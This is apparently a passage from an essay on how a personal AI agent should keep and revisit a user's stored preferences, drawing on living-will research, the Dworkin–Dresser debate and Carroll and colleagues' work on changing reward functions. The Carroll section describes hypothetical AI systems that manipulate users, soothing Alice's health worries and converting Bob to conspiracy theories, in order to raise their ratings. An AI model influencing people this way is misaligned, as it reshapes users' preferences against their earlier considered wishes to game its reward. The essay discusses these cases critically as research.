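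Reading her the old entry first creates a different problem, because the entry becomes a default. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) randomly gave patients with incurable lung disease one of three legally valid forms. Of the 94 patients in the main analysis, 77% chose care focused on comfort when the form had that option already ticked, 61% when nothing was ticked, and 43% when care focused on extending life was already ticked. If the groups were alike, at least 34% of patients would have chosen comfort with the first form but not with the last.

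An investigator later phoned the patients, explained the ticked boxes, read their choices back and offered to change them. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a choice about treatment. The other 93 patients' approval is weak evidence that the form had captured a settled preference. They may have come to agree with what they had signed, but the choice blindness experiments showed how easily people accept a record that somebody reads back to them.

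The larger trial in *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) produced a similar pattern. Among the 264 patients who returned valid forms, 64% chose comfort when that option was already ticked, compared with 38% when life extension was ticked. The type of form made no difference to where patients died, how often they went into hospital or any other clinical outcome.

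### The case against living wills

Fagerlin and Schneider argued that living wills had failed as a policy and could not be fixed. They found problems at every step a living will depends on. A person has to write one, know what they will want, express it clearly and get it to whoever makes the decision, and the decision-maker has to understand and follow it.

Only about 18% of Americans had a living will. Early living-will forms were too vague to apply, and people could not fully understand the detailed ones that replaced them. When 182 patients with living wills went into hospital, only 16% of their charts contained the document. Of 201 older people who considered a treatment, 12% accepted it when the description was negative and 30% when it was positive, and 77% changed their minds at least once as the description changed.

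Across many studies, relatives correctly predicted a patient's choices about 70% of the time. In a randomized trial, relatives who could read the patient's living will predicted no better than relatives who couldn't, even if they had just discussed it with the patient. A separate study found that living wills did improve the predictions of emergency doctors, who had never met the patients.

An agent on its first day is more like the emergency doctor than the relative, so a profile could help it considerably. After a year of booking Ines's flights, the agent may have learned more from her choices than from the interview, so the old profile could add very little.

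### Appointing a person and planning repeatedly

Supporters of living wills reply that the documents comfort families and get patients and doctors talking. Fagerlin and Schneider accept some evidence of comfort, but point out that feeling more confident did not make relatives more accurate. They recommend a durable power of attorney instead, which names a person to decide. The patient has one fairly simple choice, and the proxy will know facts about the illness that nobody could have predicted.

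In two large American studies, 71% and 78% of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor rather than have their own stated preferences followed. These patients care about who decides at least as much as what is decided, and a list of treatments can't record whom they want to decide.

Proxies also make mistakes. *I Wish I Knew*, a survey of 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland, compared what people believed their partners wanted with what the partners said. Even those who felt they knew were wrong about the importance of living without pain in 7% of cases and about the importance of choosing where to die in 42%. According to *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, talking beforehand made people more confident in deciding for a partner but might not have made them more accurate.

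Another option is to repeat the conversation as the illness develops. Murali and colleagues support this, but they doubt that even repeated planning can keep a record of preferences current. Three trials in their review found that a planning session between interviews had no significant effect on whether preferences changed. Murali and colleagues want planning to focus more on preparing patients and families for decisions as they arise, and less on writing those decisions down in advance.

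### What carries over to an agent

Ines also faces the problems of knowing and expressing a future preference, but the profile reaches the decision-maker much more easily because OpenClaw loads it at the start of every session.

The biggest difference is that a living will takes effect when its author can no longer answer questions, whereas Ines usually can. Her agent doesn't need to guess whether something she said last June applies to today's flight if it can message her. She also sees the results of some decisions and can correct them, whereas a decision about where a patient dies can't be corrected after the death.

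In other ways the agent's position is worse. Doctors and relatives read a living will skeptically. In one study that Fagerlin and Schneider describe, they did not treat it as applicable until they saw the patient as "absolutely, hopelessly ill". That caution can stop the will from taking effect, but it also protects patients from instructions written for a different situation. An agent may lack that caution and apply "Prefer the cheapest flight" in a situation the user did not have in mind.

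The advice to appoint a person does carry over. Ines could name her older brother to answer for her when she is on a plane or under anesthesia. The agent should send him the actual options along with her profile entry, and let him decide only what can't wait. For anything else, it should wait for Ines, because her brother may be wrong about a third of the time.

### The earlier choice or the present person

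Suppose Ines told the agent in March, "Keep my monthly visit to Dad, even if I ask you to cancel because I'm tired." In October she is tired and asks it to cancel. Both instructions are sincere, and asking her again in a different way won't show which one the agent should follow.

In 1993, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for following the earlier choice. He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to enjoy her days, and imagined that while healthy she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. Dworkin distinguished her *experiential interests*, such as enjoying music or food, from her *critical interests* in living a life she judged to be good. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer judge her life as a whole. Dworkin therefore argued that respecting her autonomy means following the judgment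 she made while healthy, even though she now seems content.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 that decisions should protect the patient as she is now. Margo would lose a life she enjoys for the sake of convictions that no longer mean anything to her. People who sign such documents often know little about living with dementia, and they can't revise their choice once they have experienced it. Many people also don't care about giving their lives an overall shape, so Dworkin may be relying on a concern that the signer never had. On a more radical version of the objection, severe dementia can break so many psychological connections that the signer and the patient are no longer the same person, and the signer would have been deciding for somebody else.

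The weakness of Dworkin's position is that the signer may have been badly informed, while Dresser's leaves people with little power to protect what they care about from a later state they fear. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that both had overlooked the ability of many people with Alzheimer's to value things, as well as enjoy them, even after losing track of their life story. If so, a patient's present wishes can have some of the authority that Dworkin gave only to earlier ones.

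The two positions usually lead to the same result for Ines. Dworkin gave Margo's earlier choice authority because she could no longer make a new one of the same kind. Ines can reconsider, so her October decision is as much an exercise of her autonomy as her March one. Dresser would also side with the person who is now tired, so on either view the agent should let Ines cancel.

Dworkin and Dresser would disagree if, for example, Ines were delirious with a fever and told the agent to cancel every future visit. The March entry should stand on Dworkin's reasoning, but on Dresser's the agent should ask what would be good for Ines in her present state, which might be to cancel this week's trip. The agent can avoid most of this dispute by postponing any decision that can wait until she recovers.

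Her March instruction was about how to treat a later request, so it would be pointless if the agent ignored it. The agent could show her the entry with her reason for it and ask once whether she still wants to cancel. If she says yes, it should cancel that visit and leave the entry in place until she says she rejects it for the future too. If she wants more protection from her own tiredness, she can arrange in advance for a one-day delay. An agent should be very reluctant to refuse a competent user's request because of an old conversation.

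### Agents that change the preferences they serve

In the kidney studies, it was already hard to tell a considered change from an arbitrary one. An agent makes this harder because it may have caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food, then later asks for help ordering fast food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her worries. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

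Carroll and colleagues use a simpler example for the mathematics. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. But it also turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the total after *n* conspiracy theories is

−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2)

The total is positive from the third step onwards. A system that plans at least three steps ahead and maximizes Bob's rating at each moment will therefore convert him, even though nobody told it to.

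The same numbers could describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, so they aren't enough to establish that this influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the same influence look desirable, so a developer has to decide which version of the person should count. They compare eight ways to make that decision.

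| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives no credit for helping them develop further, and can still reward influence |
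| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays off immediately, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Often permits only inaction |

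An agent that always follows its first interview comes close to optimizing the initial-reward objective. It gains nothing by making Ines easier to please later, but if she gave the interview under someone's influence, the agent will preserve that influence. Fulfilling a first wish can also change the person who made it. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant helps a man achieve his ambition to become a poet, and he then hates being one. If the assistant still serves his original ambition, it will keep encouraging him to write.

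The ParetoUD objective suggests a rule for Ines's agent. If a flight is better by both her old standards and her new ones, the agent can book it without deciding which standards count, but if the flight is better by one set and worse by the other, the agent should ask her.

These results are theoretical. The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the developer knows exactly what each version of the person wants and how the AI would affect it. The results prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often real agents change their users. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of which preferences count, people manage to help friends whose preferences change.

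### Why behavior can mislead the agent

Learning from what Ines does instead of from old interviews may be no safer, because once the agent is working, her behavior is partly a response to it. Carroll and colleagues warn that even regular retraining may not correct a locked-in preference, since a person the AI has influenced may express the influenced preference again.

The same problem can arise without any change in what Ines wants. Suppose that when she compares two flights properly, she picks the faster one 60% of the time. But she is busy, and on half of her trips she accepts whichever flight the agent lists first. If the profile says "Prefer the cheapest flight" and the agent therefore lists the cheaper flight first, she will take it with probability

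0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70

The agent will see her choose the cheaper flight 70% of the time and conclude that the profile is right. If it had started with "Prefer the fastest flight" and listed the faster flight first, she would have chosen that flight 80% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), and the agent would have concluded that the opposite entry was right. More bookings would only make it more confident. If it books without showing her the options, it learns even less, because her silence could mean that she approves or that she never looked.

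Listing the flights in random order would remove this bias. Ines would then choose the faster flight 55% of the time, a slim majority for the right option. The agent should also record whether it recommended an option or listed it first, and give more weight to choices she made without its help.

Random order can't undo a real change in her preferences. If a year of cheap flights has made an extra $60 seem extravagant to Ines, she will choose the slower flight in any order. But the agent can show her what she said before it started booking for her and ask what changed.

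### A schedule for asking again

Medical research offers little guidance on when to ask again. HPCO's *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a summary of Robinson and colleagues' 2025 review of 40 studies, reports that the evidence does not clearly show how often to review a care plan, which parts to review or for whom. The schedule below is therefore a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

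*Fixed dates.* The agent should repeat important questions about a week after the interview, when any temporary shift from an AI conversation has had time to fade, and then perhaps every six months, though that interval is a guess. *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* (Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2019) reports that, of 104 patients, 81% had the same preference after one month and 68% throughout the follow-up. But Murali and colleagues found no clear link between the length of a study and the share of patients who changed their preferences.

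Ines should answer each question again before she sees her old answer, so that she doesn't just accept it as a default. Some answers will differ even if her values haven't changed, about five out of 20 if she gives her usual answer 85% of the time. When two answers differ, the agent should show her both and ask about the difference before replacing the old one.

*Life events.* A new job, a move, an illness or a death in the family should prompt a review of the entries it could affect. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86% of 85 older people in Spain kept their preferences for 18 months, and illness and the death of a relative were among the few predictors of change. But nine studies of changes in health in the review by Auriemma and colleagues together showed no consistent effect on preferences. People's wishes after a hospital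 stay often returned to what they had been, so the agent should save answers from such a period as temporary and ask again after three to six months.

*Repeated overrides.* Suppose an entry comes from a single question, so it has a 15% chance of recording the opposite of Ines's usual preference. If she sees every booking and overrides those that don't suit her that day, one override raises the chance that the entry is wrong to 50%, and a second in a row raises it to 85%. If the entry was instead the majority answer from three separate days, the chance is 27% after one override and about two-thirds after two. For either kind of entry, it is therefore reasonable for the agent to ask again after two overrides in a row. It should ask whether the entry is wrong or only lacks an exception, since both overrides may have been for visits to her father. These figures come from a simple model, not from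 observing anyone's agent.

An agent should ask again when it faces a new kind of decision. If Ines described how she likes to travel for family visits, the agent should ask before applying her answers to work trips, and certainly before applying her views on thrift to her father's care. Living wills often failed because they did not describe the situation that arose, which is a good reason for this rule. Researchers have not tested how well an agent can recognize that a decision is new.

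The agent should also keep a dated log of old entries, separate from the file it reads before acting. People's memories are a poor substitute, as Sharman and colleagues found. The log should include reasons, because Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021), in *Same, same, but different*, found that older adults in Sweden sometimes kept a choice while their reasons changed, and sometimes changed a choice while their reasons stayed the same. Neither study tested whether a log leads to better decisions. For Ines's flights, it could look like this:

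> On 14 June 2026, the agent asked her whether she would pay $60 more to arrive three hours sooner. She said, "Probably not. I hate wasting money." On 21 August and 2 September, she rejected the cheaper flight and took the faster one. Both trips were to see her father, and the agent had listed the cheaper flight first both times. On 5 September, the agent asked the June question again without showing her the old answer. She said she would pay, because her father now goes to bed at eight. After seeing both answers, she kept the new one for visits to him and the old one for other trips. The agent will ask again in March 2027, or sooner if his routine changes.
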